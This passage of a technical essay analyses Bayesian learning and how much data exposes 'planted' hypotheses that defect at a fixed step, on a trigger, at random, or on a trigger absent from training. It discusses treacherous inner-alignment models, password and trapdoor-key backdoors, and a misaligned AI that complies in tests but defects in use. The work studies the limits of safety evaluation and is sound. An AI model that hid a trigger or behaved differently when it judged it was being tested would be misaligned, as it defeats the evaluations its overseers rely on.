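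Vovk's theorem holds for every possible sequence of observations and assumes neither absolute continuity nor a true process. A sceptic starts with one unit of play money against each of two forecasters and bets at the prices implied by that forecaster's probabilities, without ever going into debt. Vovk constructs a betting strategy which guarantees that either the two forecasters' probabilities for the whole future converge, or the sceptic's money grows without limit against at least one of them. A large gain discredits a forecaster because, if the forecaster's probabilities are right, the sceptic has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever turning one unit into 1,000.

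Next-step forecasts have a version with explicit numbers. Vovk proved exact results of this kind in an earlier paper, *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (2018). For zeros and ones, one such bound reduces to

$$\ln K_1+\ln K_2\ \ge\ \sum_{t}\delta_t^2$$

where $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the sceptic's holdings against the two forecasters and $\delta_t$ is the gap between their probabilities of a 1 at step *t*. If the gap is 0.25 at every step, the right-hand side passes 13.8 after 222 steps. The product of the holdings is then at least a million, so at least one of them has reached 1,000.

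This works well against a forecaster who is regularly wrong. But a gap can't exceed 1, so a gap that occurs only once adds at most one nat to the guaranteed sum. That is a factor of 2.7 for the two holdings combined, which is too small to discredit a forecaster. A single defection may still expose a planted hypothesis that gave the actual outcome a probability near zero, but the bound does not guarantee this.

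### How many surprises are possible?

Economists have derived finite bounds while studying reputation. The survey *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) illustrates them with a firm that serves a new customer in each period. The firm chooses high or low effort, and the customer buys a customized product if they think high effort is likely enough and a standard one otherwise. When the customer buys the customized product, the firm earns 2 from high effort and 3 from low effort. When the customer buys the standard product, the firm earns 1 from low effort. Customers give a small prior weight to the hypothesis that the firm is "committed", meaning that it always chooses high effort.

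Suppose this prior weight is 1 in 1,000, customers see all past efforts, and the firm always works hard. In any period when a customer gives high effort a probability of one half or less, the high effort that follows at least doubles the weight on commitment. Ten doublings would push the weight above 1, so this can happen in at most nine periods. In all the remaining periods, the customer expects high effort and buys the customized product. The same argument limits the number of mistakes a weighted majority makes.

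The calculation is harder when customers see only a noisy signal of effort. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine solved this case in 1992 with a martingale argument. Sorin (1999), in *Merging, Reputation, and Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, simplified the argument and connected it to merging. Gossner (2011), in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*, gave a shorter proof using KL divergence. The proof's central inequality is the cumulative error bound, with the committed type in place of the truth. If the firm acts as the committed type would, the customers' expected next-step errors add up to at most ln(1/*w*).

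For example, suppose the signal is good with probability 2/3 after high effort and 1/3 after low effort. A customer who considers high effort no more likely than low effort expects a good signal with probability at most 1/2. If the firm is working hard, that forecast has an expected error of at least 0.057 nats in each period. With a prior weight of 1 in 1,000, the total expected error is at most 6.9 nats, so the expected number of periods with such a forecast is at most 122. A prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ raises the limit to about 1,220. Noise makes the limit about twelve times as large as it would be if customers saw the effort itself.

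*Entropy bounds on Bayesian learning* (Gossner and Tomala, 2008) bounds the average next-step error over the first *n* observations, using the KL divergence between the true and the believed probabilities of those observations. The bound does not require absolute continuity over the infinite future. For the learner with a smooth prior over coin biases, the divergence grows only logarithmically in *n*, so the average error still goes to zero.

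These bounds count surprises only while the firm keeps working hard. A firm that plans to cheat can also work hard for 499 periods and then make a low effort in period 500, so customers can learn to expect high effort without learning whether the firm is committed to it. The inequality also covers this firm if customers gave its actual plan some prior weight, but the low effort in period 500 may then be one of the surprises that the bound allows.

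Mailath and Samuelson also describe a result they proved with Martin Cripps on whether such a pretence can last. If signals are noisy but customers could identify any fixed behaviour from enough of them, a strategic firm's reputation for commitment is temporary in every equilibrium. This is encouraging, but the result puts no bound on how long the reputation lasts. It also relies on the firm's incentive to cheat repeatedly, and a planted hypothesis that defects once need not behave like such a firm.

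The surprise bounds are sensitive to small errors in the list of hypotheses. Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, considers customers who believe that a committed firm would produce good signals slightly more often than high effort really does. However small the error, a sufficiently patient strategic firm gains nothing from its reputation. With the signal probabilities above, its payoff is then at most about 1 per period, while it could secure nearly 2 if customers had accurate beliefs. This happens because the error accumulates. If customers expect good signals from a committed firm 67.7% of the time instead of 66.7%, the commitment hypothesis loses only 0.0002 nats per period relative to a hypothesis with the right frequency, but after about 30,000 periods its odds have fallen by a factor of 1,000.

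### Merging with planted hypotheses on the list

For a mixture containing the truth, the whole-future distance equals the rivals' combined weight multiplied by the distance between the truth and the rivals' average forecast. Blackwell and Dubins proved that this product goes to zero. In the three-hypothesis example, it is 1/3 times 3/4 just before step 100, or 0.25 again. If the trigger came at step one million, the distance would fall to about 0.25 within about a dozen bits and then stay there for almost a million steps. The theorem allows this because it gives no rate, and merging can be arbitrarily slow. Vovk knows of no whole-future result with explicit finite bounds and considers finding one an important problem.

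The list with 999 rivals that fail one at a time shows that a mixture can forecast the next step accurately and still be badly wrong about the long run. At step 1 the mixture gives an immediate 0 a probability of only 0.001, but it gives 0.999 to a 0 appearing at some point, which the truth rules out. The whole-future distance therefore starts at 0.999. It is still 0.9 after 990 correct majority predictions and reaches zero only when the last rival fails at step 999.

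A learner cannot measure this distance directly, because that requires knowing the true probabilities. It can check its calibration, which is whether events it forecasts at 70% happen about 70% of the time. But calibration is a long-run average, so a single bad forecast in a million barely changes it. Kalai, Lehrer and Smorodinsky (2012) study how calibration relates to merging in *Calibrated Forecasting and Merging*.

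Merging also does not require the weight of a planted hypothesis to go to zero. If bit 100 in the three-hypothesis example is a 0, the distance is exactly zero from then on, even though the planted hypothesis keeps a weight of 2/3. This does no harm to forecasts of those bits, but it is a problem for someone who wants to use the leading hypothesis to answer a different question, such as what would have happened under other conditions.

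The guarantee also holds only for histories that the true process can produce. Mailath and Samuelson give an example in which this matters even without an adversary. A firm chooses its effort only after a customer decides to buy. Customers who expect low effort don't buy, so they never see what the firm would have done. Their pessimism can last forever, even if they give positive weight to the firm being committed to high effort. Their forecasts of what they will observe are still accurate, because they correctly predict that nobody will buy.

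An adversarial hypothesis can exploit the same gap. Suppose the operators of a plant never shut off its cooling pump while a learner collects data. Hypotheses that agree about the plant while the pump is running keep the same odds relative to one another, whatever they predict about a shutdown. Because the operators' behavior is part of the true process, the learner's predictions can merge with that process completely and still be disastrously wrong about what would happen if the pump were shut off. If an operator relies on those predictions and shuts it off, the resulting history has probability zero under the original process, so the theorem no longer applies.

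## How much data exposes a hypothesis that defects selectively?

The amount of data needed to expose a planted hypothesis depends on what sets off its defection. The merging theorems give no rate, and the formula for regular errors divides by an average loss that may be tiny or zero for a hypothesis that copies the truth almost everywhere. But the update rule for the odds gives definite answers once we specify when the hypothesis defects. There are four main possibilities:

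- It defects at a step fixed in advance, such as step 100.
- It defects on a certain input, which appears in the training data with probability *p*.
- It defects at random, with probability *q* at every step.
- It defects on an input that never appears in the training data.

The table gives the number of observations needed for odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the truth. Both *p* and *q* are one in a million, and each appearance of the trigger lowers the planted hypothesis's log-odds relative to the truth by one bit.

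| When it defects | Equal prior weights | Planted side starts 2¹⁰⁰ times heavier | What sets the amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At a fixed step | 10 or far more | 110 or far more | How the prior spreads weight over later steps |
| On a trigger seen in training | 10 million | 110 million | Trigger frequency times loss per sighting |
| At random | 6.9 million | 76 million | Defection rate |
| On a trigger absent from training | No amount is enough | No amount is enough | Prior odds, which never change |

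The head start of 2¹⁰⁰ is based on a remark by Christiano in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. He says it would not be surprising if an intended model took 100 more bits to specify than a treacherous one, given models a trillion bits long.

### Defection at a fixed step

Philosophers know this kind of hypothesis from Nelson Goodman's "grue" problem. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) illustrates it by comparing the hypothesis that all emeralds are green with the hypothesis that those found until 2020 are green and all later ones are blue. Every green emerald found before the change date supports both equally well.

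The learner doesn't know the step *T* at which a planted hypothesis will defect, so suppose its list contains one for every possible step, with prior weight *v(T)*. Suppose also that each one gives probability zero to what actually happens at its own step. Its odds then drop to zero at that step, and the update rule gives, after *t* steps,

$$\frac{\text{weight of all planted hypotheses}}{\text{weight of the truth}}=\frac{1}{w}\sum_{T>t}v(T)$$

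where *w* is the truth's prior weight. The sum is the tail of the prior, meaning the weight that it gave to defections still to come. Each observation removes one term from the front of the sum and leaves the rest alone, so the speed of learning depends entirely on how the prior spreads its weight over *T*. Here are three spreads for which a short calculation gives the answer:

| *v(T)* proportional to | Share left after 1,000 steps | Share left after a million steps | Steps to cut the share to 1/1,000 | Steps if it must also overcome 2¹⁰⁰ |
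| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2⁻ᵀ | 10⁻³⁰¹ | 10⁻³⁰¹⁰³⁰ | 10 | 110 |
| 1/*T*² | 0.0006 | 0.0000006 | 608 | 8 × 10³² |
| 1/(*T* log² *T*) | 0.07 | 0.03 | about 10²⁰⁶ | a number with 2.6 × 10³² digits |

With weights of 2⁻ᵀ, every ten steps cut the planted share by a factor of about 1,000, and a head start of 2¹⁰⁰ adds only 100 steps. With weights of 1/*T*², the share shrinks like 1/*t*, so cutting it by another factor of ten takes ten times as many steps. With the last spread, the share shrinks much more slowly, and halving it requires squaring the number of steps.

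A prior based on program length gives a tail at least as heavy as the previous one. A planted hypothesis can reuse the program for the truth and add an instruction to defect at step *T*. The instruction takes a fixed number of bits plus *K(T)*, the length of the shortest program that prints *T*, so the hypothesis's prior weight is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵀ⁾. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives the standard upper limit on *K(T)* as log₂ *T* + 2 log₂ log *T* plus a constant. The weight is therefore at least a constant times 1/(*T* log² *T*).

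Exposing a hypothesis that defects at a particular step can take far more data, because short programs can print enormous numbers. The expression 9^9^9^9 takes seven characters, or 56 bits, and the number of digits in its value is itself 369 million digits long. A hypothesis that defects at that step needs 56 bits to specify its trigger, and no feasible amount of data will reach that step.

No formula that a computer can evaluate gives a long enough wait for every target. Suppose someone proposes a formula *f(n)* for the number of steps that brings the tail below 2⁻ⁿ. A program can print *f(n)* + 1 by evaluating the formula. The program needs a fixed number of bits for the formula and at most about 2 log₂ *n* bits for *n*, so the hypothesis that defects at that step has a weight of at least a constant times 1/*n*². For large *n* this is much more than 2⁻ⁿ, so the tail is still too heavy after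 *f(n)* steps.

Andreev (2017), in *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity*, compares the true waiting time with a version of the busy beaver function, the largest number that an *n*-bit program can print. For large *n*, the two agree up to a shift in *n* of slightly more than log₂ *n*. For a small target such as ten bits, the wait depends on the programming language and could be short.

The learner needs a prior with a known, light tail. Replacing the program-length prior 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵀ⁾, which no program can compute, with one whose weights are computable doesn't guarantee this. *Prefix and plain Kolmogorov complexity characterizations of 2-randomness* (Bauwens, 2013) shows that the tail of any computable prior is at most a constant times the tail of 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵀ⁾, so the program-length prior is the worst case. It also shows that some computable priors have tails just as heavy. The construction splits each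 weight into computable pieces and assigns them to steps in the order a computation finds them, which can only move weight to later steps.

The tail covers all future defections together, and the danger at the next step is usually much smaller. After 608 steps with 1/*T*² weights, the planted hypotheses still hold a thousandth of their original weight, but those that defect at the next step hold less than two millionths of that original weight. Hutter calculates the next-step danger for the program-length prior. After a long run of ones, the mixture gives a 0 at step *n* a probability of 2⁻ᴷ⁽ⁿ⁾, up to a constant factor. This is at most 1/*n* for most *n*, but it is much larger at simple numbers. For example, a program can specify 2²⁰ through its exponent in about nine bits, while most numbers of that size take at least 20.

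Hutter grants that these spikes look odd but doesn't find them absurd, since people expected major software failures on 1 January 2000. The spikes also help a defender somewhat. A simple trigger date gives a planted hypothesis more prior weight but is also easier to guess, so operators can take extra care on that day.

Michael Cohen argues in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that because some moments are much better than others for causing harm, many planted hypotheses should defect at the same moment, which would remove them all. Christiano replies that a learner is more likely to notice a defection when many hypotheses defect together, so a competent hypothesis has reason to avoid those moments. If Christiano is right, the competent hypotheses defect at many different steps, and each step removes little of their total prior weight.

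### A trigger that appears in training

Suppose the trigger appears at random rather than on a set date, and each example independently contains it with probability *p*. If the planted hypothesis gives the true answer probability zero whenever the trigger appears, a single example containing the trigger eliminates the hypothesis, however large its prior weight. The chance that none of the first *n* examples contains the trigger is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e⁻ᵖⁿ, which falls to 5% after 3/*p* examples.

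Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the general formula. If each example has probability *p* of containing the trigger, the trigger first appears after 1/*p* examples on average, and ln(1/η)/*p* examples reduce the chance of missing it to η. A one-in-a-million trigger therefore takes a million examples to appear on average, but a 95% chance of seeing it requires about three million, and a 99.9% chance about 6.9 million.

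Far fewer than 1/*p* examples give the learner almost no information about the trigger. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car tested on very little snow and sold to somebody who drives only in snow. Suppose that one in a million test inputs contains snow and that losses range from 0 to 1. After 100,000 tests, no method of estimating the customer's risk can guarantee an average error below 0.23. After three million tests, this lower bound falls to 0.012.

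A planted hypothesis can survive many sightings if it gives the true answer some probability. In that case its head start matters again. Each sighting costs it a certain number of bits, so the average loss per example is *p* times that number. This average is the KL divergence, and the formula for regular errors applies:

$$n\approx\frac{\text{head start in bits}+\log_2(\text{target odds})}{p\times\text{bits lost per sighting}}$$

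If the defecting hypothesis starts 100 bits ahead and loses one bit per sighting, the learner needs 110 sightings to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 (ten bits) against it. At *p* = 10⁻⁶, that takes about 1.1 × 10⁸ examples. The number of sightings varies by chance, so a 95% chance of reaching the target requires nearly 1.3 × 10⁸ examples.

The amount of data needed depends heavily on the loss per sighting, as the same calculation shows for other planted hypotheses. In every row, the true hypothesis assigns probability 1 to its answer, and the head start and target are the same as before.

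| Probability the planted hypothesis gives the true answer | Bits lost per sighting | Sightings needed | Examples at *p* = 10⁻⁶ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | unlimited | 1 | 1 million |
| 0.001 | 10 | 11 | 11 million |
| 0.5 | 1 | 110 | 110 million |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 720 | 720 million |
| 0.99 | 0.0145 | 7,600 | 7.6 billion |

The hypotheses that are hardest to expose also distort the forecast least. Even if the hypothesis in the last row held all the weight, the mixture's forecast at the trigger would be off by only 0.01. An error that small might be harmless in a weather forecast, but it matters if somebody's decision to take a dangerous action depends on a one-percent chance.

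When the trigger could be anywhere, a tester who can choose the inputs does only somewhat better than one who waits for them. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, construct a world with *M* branches and *M* policies (rules for choosing actions). All the policies earn the same reward, and each behaves unusually only on its own branch. A tester who inspects one branch at a time needs at least 0.95*M* − 1 queries to identify the policy with 95% probability. For a million branches, that is 949,999 queries, compared with three million for random sampling at *p* = 1/*M*. Choosing the inputs reduces the number of queries by a factor of three because the tester never checks the same branch twice.

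If the tester sees only noisy samples of behaviour, Shihab and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to *M*/β, where *M* is the number of possible triggers and β is the KL divergence per sample at the trigger. For a million possible triggers and 0.1 nats per sample, the constants in their proof give a minimum of about 8.9 million samples to keep the sum of the false-alarm and miss rates to at most one third. So many are needed because only samples taken at the trigger carry any information, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger has to divide the samples among all the candidates. However, Shihab and colleagues also find that testing can be easy even with exponentially many policies when a single query reveals a lot about which policy is running.

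*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proves a more encouraging result for examples that come from the same source as the inputs the system will meet in use. The total probability of all failures that testing has not yet found never rises as random tests accumulate, and it tends to zero, provided the possible outcomes are countable.

The theorem gives no rate, but one can be derived for a fixed number of triggers. After *n* tests, a trigger of probability *p* adds on average *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ to the total probability of undiscovered triggers. This contribution is at most about 1/(2.7*n*) for any *p*. With 1,000 triggers and a million tests, the expected chance of meeting an undiscovered trigger in a single use is at most one in 2,700. A trigger too rare to find in testing is also rare in use, as long as the source of inputs stays the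 same.

A planted hypothesis might also lose weight on examples without the trigger. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that theories with hidden agendas face two penalties. Their extra instructions lower their prior weight, with ten extra bits reducing it by a factor of 1,024, and planning for the agenda uses computation that would otherwise improve their predictions. If this is right, even small effects would be enough. Losing a millionth of a bit of accuracy per example removes weight as fast, on average, as a one-in-a-million trigger with a loss of one bit. However, the second penalty depends on a tight limit on computation. An ideal Bayesian learner doesn't penalize hypotheses for the computation they use, so a planted hypothesis that predicts perfectly outside its trigger loses no weight to the truth there.

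### Defection at random

A hypothesis may also say that a defection can happen at any step with probability *q*, without tying it to a date or an input. If the truth rules out such an event, then at every ordinary step the planted hypothesis gives the observation 1 − *q* times the probability that the truth gives it. Its weight relative to the truth after *t* steps is therefore

$$\frac{v}{w}(1-q)^t\approx\frac{v}{w}\,e^{-qt}$$

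where *v* and *w* are the two prior weights. It takes 6.9/*q* steps to reduce the ratio by a factor of 1,000, and 76/*q* to overcome a head start of 2¹⁰⁰ as well. The learner never has to see a defection, because each step without one is slight evidence against a hypothesis that expected one at some point. With *q* at one in a million, the hypothesis loses the same tiny fraction of its weight at every step, and chance plays no part in the timing.

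A hypothesis that defects with probability *q* at each step is equivalent to a mixture of hypotheses that each defect at a fixed step *T*. The weight on step *T* is multiplied by 1 − *q* each time *T* increases by one, and the 2⁻ᵀ spread is the case where *q* is one half. This tail is light, so little data is needed to expose the hypothesis unless *q* is very small.

Usually the learner doesn't know *q*. If it spreads its planted weight evenly over all values of *q* between 0 and 1, 1/(*t* + 1) of that weight is left after *t* steps. Defectors with large *q* lose weight quickly, so the remaining weight shifts toward smaller and smaller values of *q*. Reducing the total planted weight by a factor of 1,000 then takes 999 steps, and reducing it by a factor of a million takes almost a million.

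Hutter analyses this prior using an example from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who assumed the sun had risen on 1,826,213 days. A learner who considers every failure rate equally likely gives the sun a 1 in 1,826,215 chance of not rising tomorrow. This learner never becomes confident that the sun will always rise, because the hypothesis that it never fails has zero prior weight. Hutter then gives that hypothesis half the prior weight. After *n* sunrises, its rivals hold 1/(*n* + 2) of the weight, or about one part in 1.8 million. The probability of failure tomorrow is 1/(*n* + 2)², or about one in 3.3 trillion. This probability is much smaller than the rivals' weight because most of that weight is on rivals with very low failure rates.

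If training lasts a billion steps and *q* is one in ten billion, as it might be for one of Christiano's competent hypotheses, the planted hypothesis keeps 90% of its original weight relative to the truth. But it also has only about a 10% chance of defecting during the next billion steps. A participant in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* uses this point to argue for testing, saying that running a system in *n* simulated environments drawn from the same source as the real one should reduce its probability of failure to roughly 1/*n*. Another participant accepts that this might deal with random defection, but objects that it does nothing about defection triggered by a condition absent from training.

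### A trigger that never appears in training

If the trigger has probability zero in the training data, even a trillion examples leave the prior odds unchanged, so a planted hypothesis with a head start of 2¹⁰⁰ still has the full head start.

The participants discuss a system that could behave well until it learns that somebody has factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. A secret password has nearly the same effect. A random 128-bit string matches a random 128-bit password with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so the 3/*p* rule calls for about 10³⁹ examples, which is too many to be practical.

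Srivastava proves a stronger version using trapdoor functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. If such functions exist, whoever holds the key can make the trigger appear in every input during use, while a tester without the key and with realistic computing power can hardly tell the system from a safe one. This result depends on the key. Srivastava also shows that if triggers are scattered at random over all possible inputs, ordinary use hits them, on average, only as often as testing does. A trigger that tests cannot find is therefore a serious danger mainly when somebody can supply it on purpose or when conditions in use differ from those in testing.

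A capable AI system might find such a difference by itself. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) models a misaligned AI that sometimes sees evidence about whether it is being tested. For some combinations of the AI's preferences and how often it sees this evidence, it always complies in tests but may still defect in use, so more tests don't change the chance of catching it. For other combinations, testing can catch it. The usual assumption that more tests give more safety therefore depends on facts about the AI that the tester may not know.

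The training data can also be wrong at the trigger, as in the example from Bengio and colleagues where the true hypothesis predicts when harm occurs and its rival predicts when harm is recorded. Suppose that the log covers 10,000 days and contains 500 incidents, all recorded correctly, so the odds between the two hypotheses are still the prior odds. Then somebody disconnects the sensor, harm occurs, and the log shows no harm. The true hypothesis gave a report of harm a probability of 99%, while the rival accounted for the disconnected sensor and gave the actual entry a probability close to 1. Each such failure moves the odds towards the rival by a factor of about 100, so three move them by a factor of about a million.

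Seeing the trigger helps the learner only if the data show the right answer there. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* similarly has to require that evaluators who make mistakes eventually become able to detect every kind of failure.

Bengio and colleagues point out that the learner still has some protection before the first failure. Both hypotheses keep substantial weight while the recording works, so a learner that consults every heavily weighted hypothesis will consult the true one. If tampering with the recorder counts as harm under the true hypothesis, the learner can try to avoid the first act of tampering.

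Developers who suspect a particular trigger can also add it to the training data. They could disconnect the sensor, stage an incident and enter the correct report by hand, which raises *p* from zero to one for those examples. At one bit per example, 110 examples would overcome a head start of 2¹⁰⁰ and reach odds of 1,000 to 1. No amount of ordinary data could do this, because *p* is zero there. The method works only against triggers that the developers think of, and a hypothesis that defects only in real failures, not staged ones, would keep its odds.

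## When does Bayesian learning fail even with unlimited data?

A hypothesis whose trigger never appears in training keeps its weight because no data bear on it. A Bayesian learner can also fail when it has unlimited data from which another method would find the truth. For independent data from a fixed source, this happens only if the true hypothesis has no prior weight of its own. The prior may spread its weight over a continuum that includes the truth, or the learner may consider only approximations to the truth.

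### What Doob and Schwartz proved

A posterior is consistent if its weight near the truth tends to one as data grow without limit, however narrowly one defines "near". Joseph Doob proved the first general consistency theorem in 1949. Kleijn (2017), in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, states it for independent observations. Under mild technical conditions, the posterior is consistent for every possible truth except those in some set with prior probability zero.

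Suppose the truth is drawn at random from the learner's prior and the data are then generated from it. In an unlimited sequence of independent observations, the frequency of each event converges to its probability, so the sequence identifies the truth. With probability one, the learner's weight on any given set of hypotheses therefore converges to one if the truth is in the set and to zero if it isn't.

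If every hypothesis on a countable list has positive prior weight, none can belong to a set of prior probability zero. By Doob's theorem, the posterior is therefore consistent whichever hypothesis is true, even if its prior weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The theorem requires that the hypotheses be distinguishable from the data, which may never happen in the three-hypothesis example. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (Choi and Ramamoorthi, 2008) also gives an example in which Doob's conclusion fails for observations that do not all follow the same distribution.

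When the class is uncountable, the exceptional set can be large. Suppose a learner spreads its prior evenly over coin biases from 0 to 0.5. Doob's theorem holds, but the exceptional set includes every bias above 0.5. A designer can fix this by extending the prior to the whole range of biases. No fix is that simple when the class contains every possible distribution, and Kleijn notes that the exceptional sets can then become very large.

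In 1965 Lorraine Schwartz published a condition that applies to a particular truth *p\**. Writing Π for the prior weight of a set of hypotheses, the condition is

$$\Pi\big(\{p:\mathrm{KL}(p^*,p)<\delta\}\big)>0\quad\text{for every }\delta>0$$

Bayesian learning can still succeed when the true hypothesis has zero prior weight, as long as, for every δ > 0, the hypotheses that lose less than δ nats per observation relative to the truth together have positive weight. A uniform prior over coin biases gives each individual bias zero weight but meets this condition. If the true bias is 0.65, the biases within about 0.02 of it lose less than 0.001 nats per toss, and together they have about 4% of the prior weight.

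Schwartz's proof compares how fast two groups of hypotheses lose likelihood relative to the truth. However small δ is, the likelihood of the group within δ of the truth falls no faster than about *e*^(−δn). If a statistical test can separate the truth from all the hypotheses outside some neighbourhood, the likelihood of those outside falls at least as fast as *e*^(−βn) for some fixed β > 0. Taking δ smaller than β shows that the outside group's share of the weight goes to zero.

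Choi and Ramamoorthi explain that such tests always exist for "weak" neighbourhoods, whose members must nearly match the truth on a finite number of chosen averages or probabilities. The tests may not exist for neighbourhoods whose members must nearly match the truth on every event at once, and Andrew Barron's example relies on this difference.

A posterior can also be consistent when Schwartz's condition fails. Kleijn considers data that fall in an interval of width 1 whose position is unknown. Two hypotheses with different positions each rule out values that the other allows, so the KL divergence between them is infinite and no prior meets the condition. The posterior still converges to the true position.

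### Freedman's priors

In 1963 David Freedman constructed an example, with positive integers as data, in which the prior fails the condition. The prior gives positive weight to every weak neighbourhood of the truth, but the posterior still converges to a false distribution *q* that Freedman chose in advance. In Kleijn's description, the prior uses two infinite lists of hypotheses, one approaching the truth and the other approaching *q*. The weights on the first list fall so quickly that the members close enough to the truth to fit a large sample have almost no weight. If those weights fall more slowly, the posterior converges to the truth.

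Some statisticians objected that building this prior requires knowing the true distribution. In 1965 Freedman answered with a prior that gives half its weight to *q* and the rest to distributions that each rule out some integer. These can come arbitrarily close to any true distribution, but if the true distribution gives every integer positive probability, each of them loses all its weight as soon as the integer it rules out appears in the data.

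A small example shows how the weights decide the outcome. Let the true probability of integer *k* be 2⁻ᵏ, and let *q* fall off more slowly, with probability (1/3)(2/3)ᵏ⁻¹. To keep the arithmetic short, let hypothesis *m* copy the truth except that it never produces *m*. After 1,000 observations, the log-likelihood of *q* is about 118 nats below that of the truth, and the smallest integer that has not appeared is usually around 10. If it is 10, the surviving hypotheses are those for *m* = 10 and any larger integers that have not appeared.

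- If hypothesis *m* has prior weight proportional to 2⁻ᵐ, the survivors hold roughly a thousandth of their group's original weight. That is a handicap of 7 nats, so they easily beat *q*.
- If the weight is proportional to *e* to the power −*e*ᵐ, hypothesis 10 starts with a handicap of about 22,000 nats, and *q* wins. More data make this worse, because the survivors' handicap grows roughly like *n*^1.44 and *q*'s loss only in proportion to *n*.

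Freedman also proved that the pairs of truth and prior for which the posterior is consistent form a "meagre", or topologically small, set. A meagre set can still have probability one, so this result does not show that Bayesian methods fail in general. Kleijn concludes only that Doob's theorem lacks a condition on the prior, and Schwartz had found one by the time Freedman's result appeared.

### A false hypothesis that wins by n! to 1

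The failure that is easiest to work out by hand involves a Dirichlet process, a standard prior over all distributions. It has a base distribution *H*, which is the learner's best guess, and a concentration α, which is the number of observations that guess counts for. Under this prior, after *j* observations, the next value is a new draw from *H* with probability α/(α + *j*) and otherwise repeats an earlier value.

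Suppose the learner gives half its prior weight to a Dirichlet process with concentration 1 and half to the hypothesis that the data come from exactly *H*. Linero (2026), in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, credits this kind of prior to Thomas Ferguson and colleagues (1992). Let *H* be the standard normal distribution, but suppose the data come from a uniform distribution between 3 and 4. Because that distribution is continuous, no value repeats exactly.

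Both halves of the prior give the first value the same density, *h(x₁)*, so the odds stay at 1 to 1. For the second value, the hypothesis *H* gives *h(x₂)*, but the Dirichlet process gives only half of that, because it had put a probability of one half on a repeat. The odds in favour of *H* double. For the third value the Dirichlet process gives one third of *h(x₃)*, so the odds triple. After *n* observations,

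$$\frac{\text{weight of }H}{\text{weight of the Dirichlet process}}=1\times2\times3\times\cdots\times n=n!$$

| Observations | Odds for *H* | Weight of *H* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 6 to 1 | 0.857 |
| 5 | 120 to 1 | 0.992 |
| 10 | 3.6 million to 1 | 0.9999997 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ to 1 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

The factor *h(x)* cancels at every step, so it makes no difference where the values fall. After ten observations between 3 and 4, the learner is almost certain of a hypothesis that gives that interval a probability of 0.13%. Without *H* as a separate hypothesis, the learner would have found the truth, because the Dirichlet process alone puts *n*/(*n* + 1) of its forecast on the values already seen after *n* observations.

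The learner has applied Bayes' rule correctly. A Dirichlet process generates only discrete distributions, so draws from them repeat values. With concentration 1, ten draws contain about three different values on average, and the chance that all ten differ is one in 3.6 million. The only other explanation on the list is *H*. Schwartz's condition fails because a discrete distribution gives probability zero to any exact value of a continuous measurement, which makes its KL divergence from the truth infinite.

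In 1986, Persi Diaconis and Freedman studied a more natural problem, estimating a quantity θ from measurements that each equal θ plus a random error. The prior for θ is a standard normal distribution, and the prior for the error distribution is a Dirichlet process with a Cauchy base (a bell-shaped distribution with heavy tails). When the true θ is 0, the posterior for some symmetric error distributions puts nearly all its weight near some value +γ at some sample sizes and near −γ at others, and it keeps switching between them forever, even though the plain average of the measurements would converge to 0 (Mildner, Giampouras and Damoulas, 2025, *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification*).

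Mildner and colleagues propose a remedy based on another way of writing Bayes' rule. The posterior is the set of weights that minimizes the expected loss on the data plus a penalty for departing from the prior, measured by KL divergence. Because this penalty can be infinite, they replace it with a bounded one, such as the total variation distance. The prior's influence then has a fixed limit, while the evidence keeps growing. Under their conditions, the new weights converge to the truth from any prior.

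One of those conditions is that hypotheses far from the truth must eventually fit the sample worse than the truth does. Mildner and colleagues apply their theorem to the location problem, but the condition seems to fail there. For any finite sample and any value of θ, an error distribution with narrow spikes in the right places can fit the sample extremely well.

### Overfitting when Schwartz's condition holds

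In 1988 Barron constructed an example in which Bayesian learning fails even though the prior meets Schwartz's condition. *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (Bariletto and Walker, 2025) gives the details. The true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. Half the prior weight goes to smooth densities indexed by a parameter θ, each with a KL divergence of exactly θ from the truth. The prior for θ is proportional to *e*^(−1/θ), which is tiny near zero but still positive, so the condition holds.

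The other half goes to densities that overfit. For each whole number *N*, the interval is divided into 2*N*² equal pieces, and group *N* contains every density that equals 2 on half of the pieces and 0 on the others. The group has a total weight proportional to 1/*N*², which its members share equally.

Each of these densities assigns zero probability to half of the interval, so it is badly wrong. But for any *n* observations, some of the densities are positive at every observation, and their likelihood is 2ⁿ times that of the truth. When *N* is much larger than *n*, these make up about one in 2ⁿ members of the group. Their higher likelihood cancels their rarity, so the group as a whole keeps its weight relative to the truth.

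The groups with *N* above *n* hold about 1/*n* of the overfitting half's original weight. The smooth half's members closest to the truth have so little prior weight that, at infinitely many sample sizes, the smooth half contributes less than a constant times *e*^(−2√n). Ignoring constants, that is 2 × 10⁻⁹ at *n* = 100, compared with 0.01 for the overfitting half. The posterior therefore puts almost all its weight on densities that overfit infinitely often as *n* grows. Schwartz's theorem still holds, because these densities give any fixed stretch of the interval nearly the right probability.

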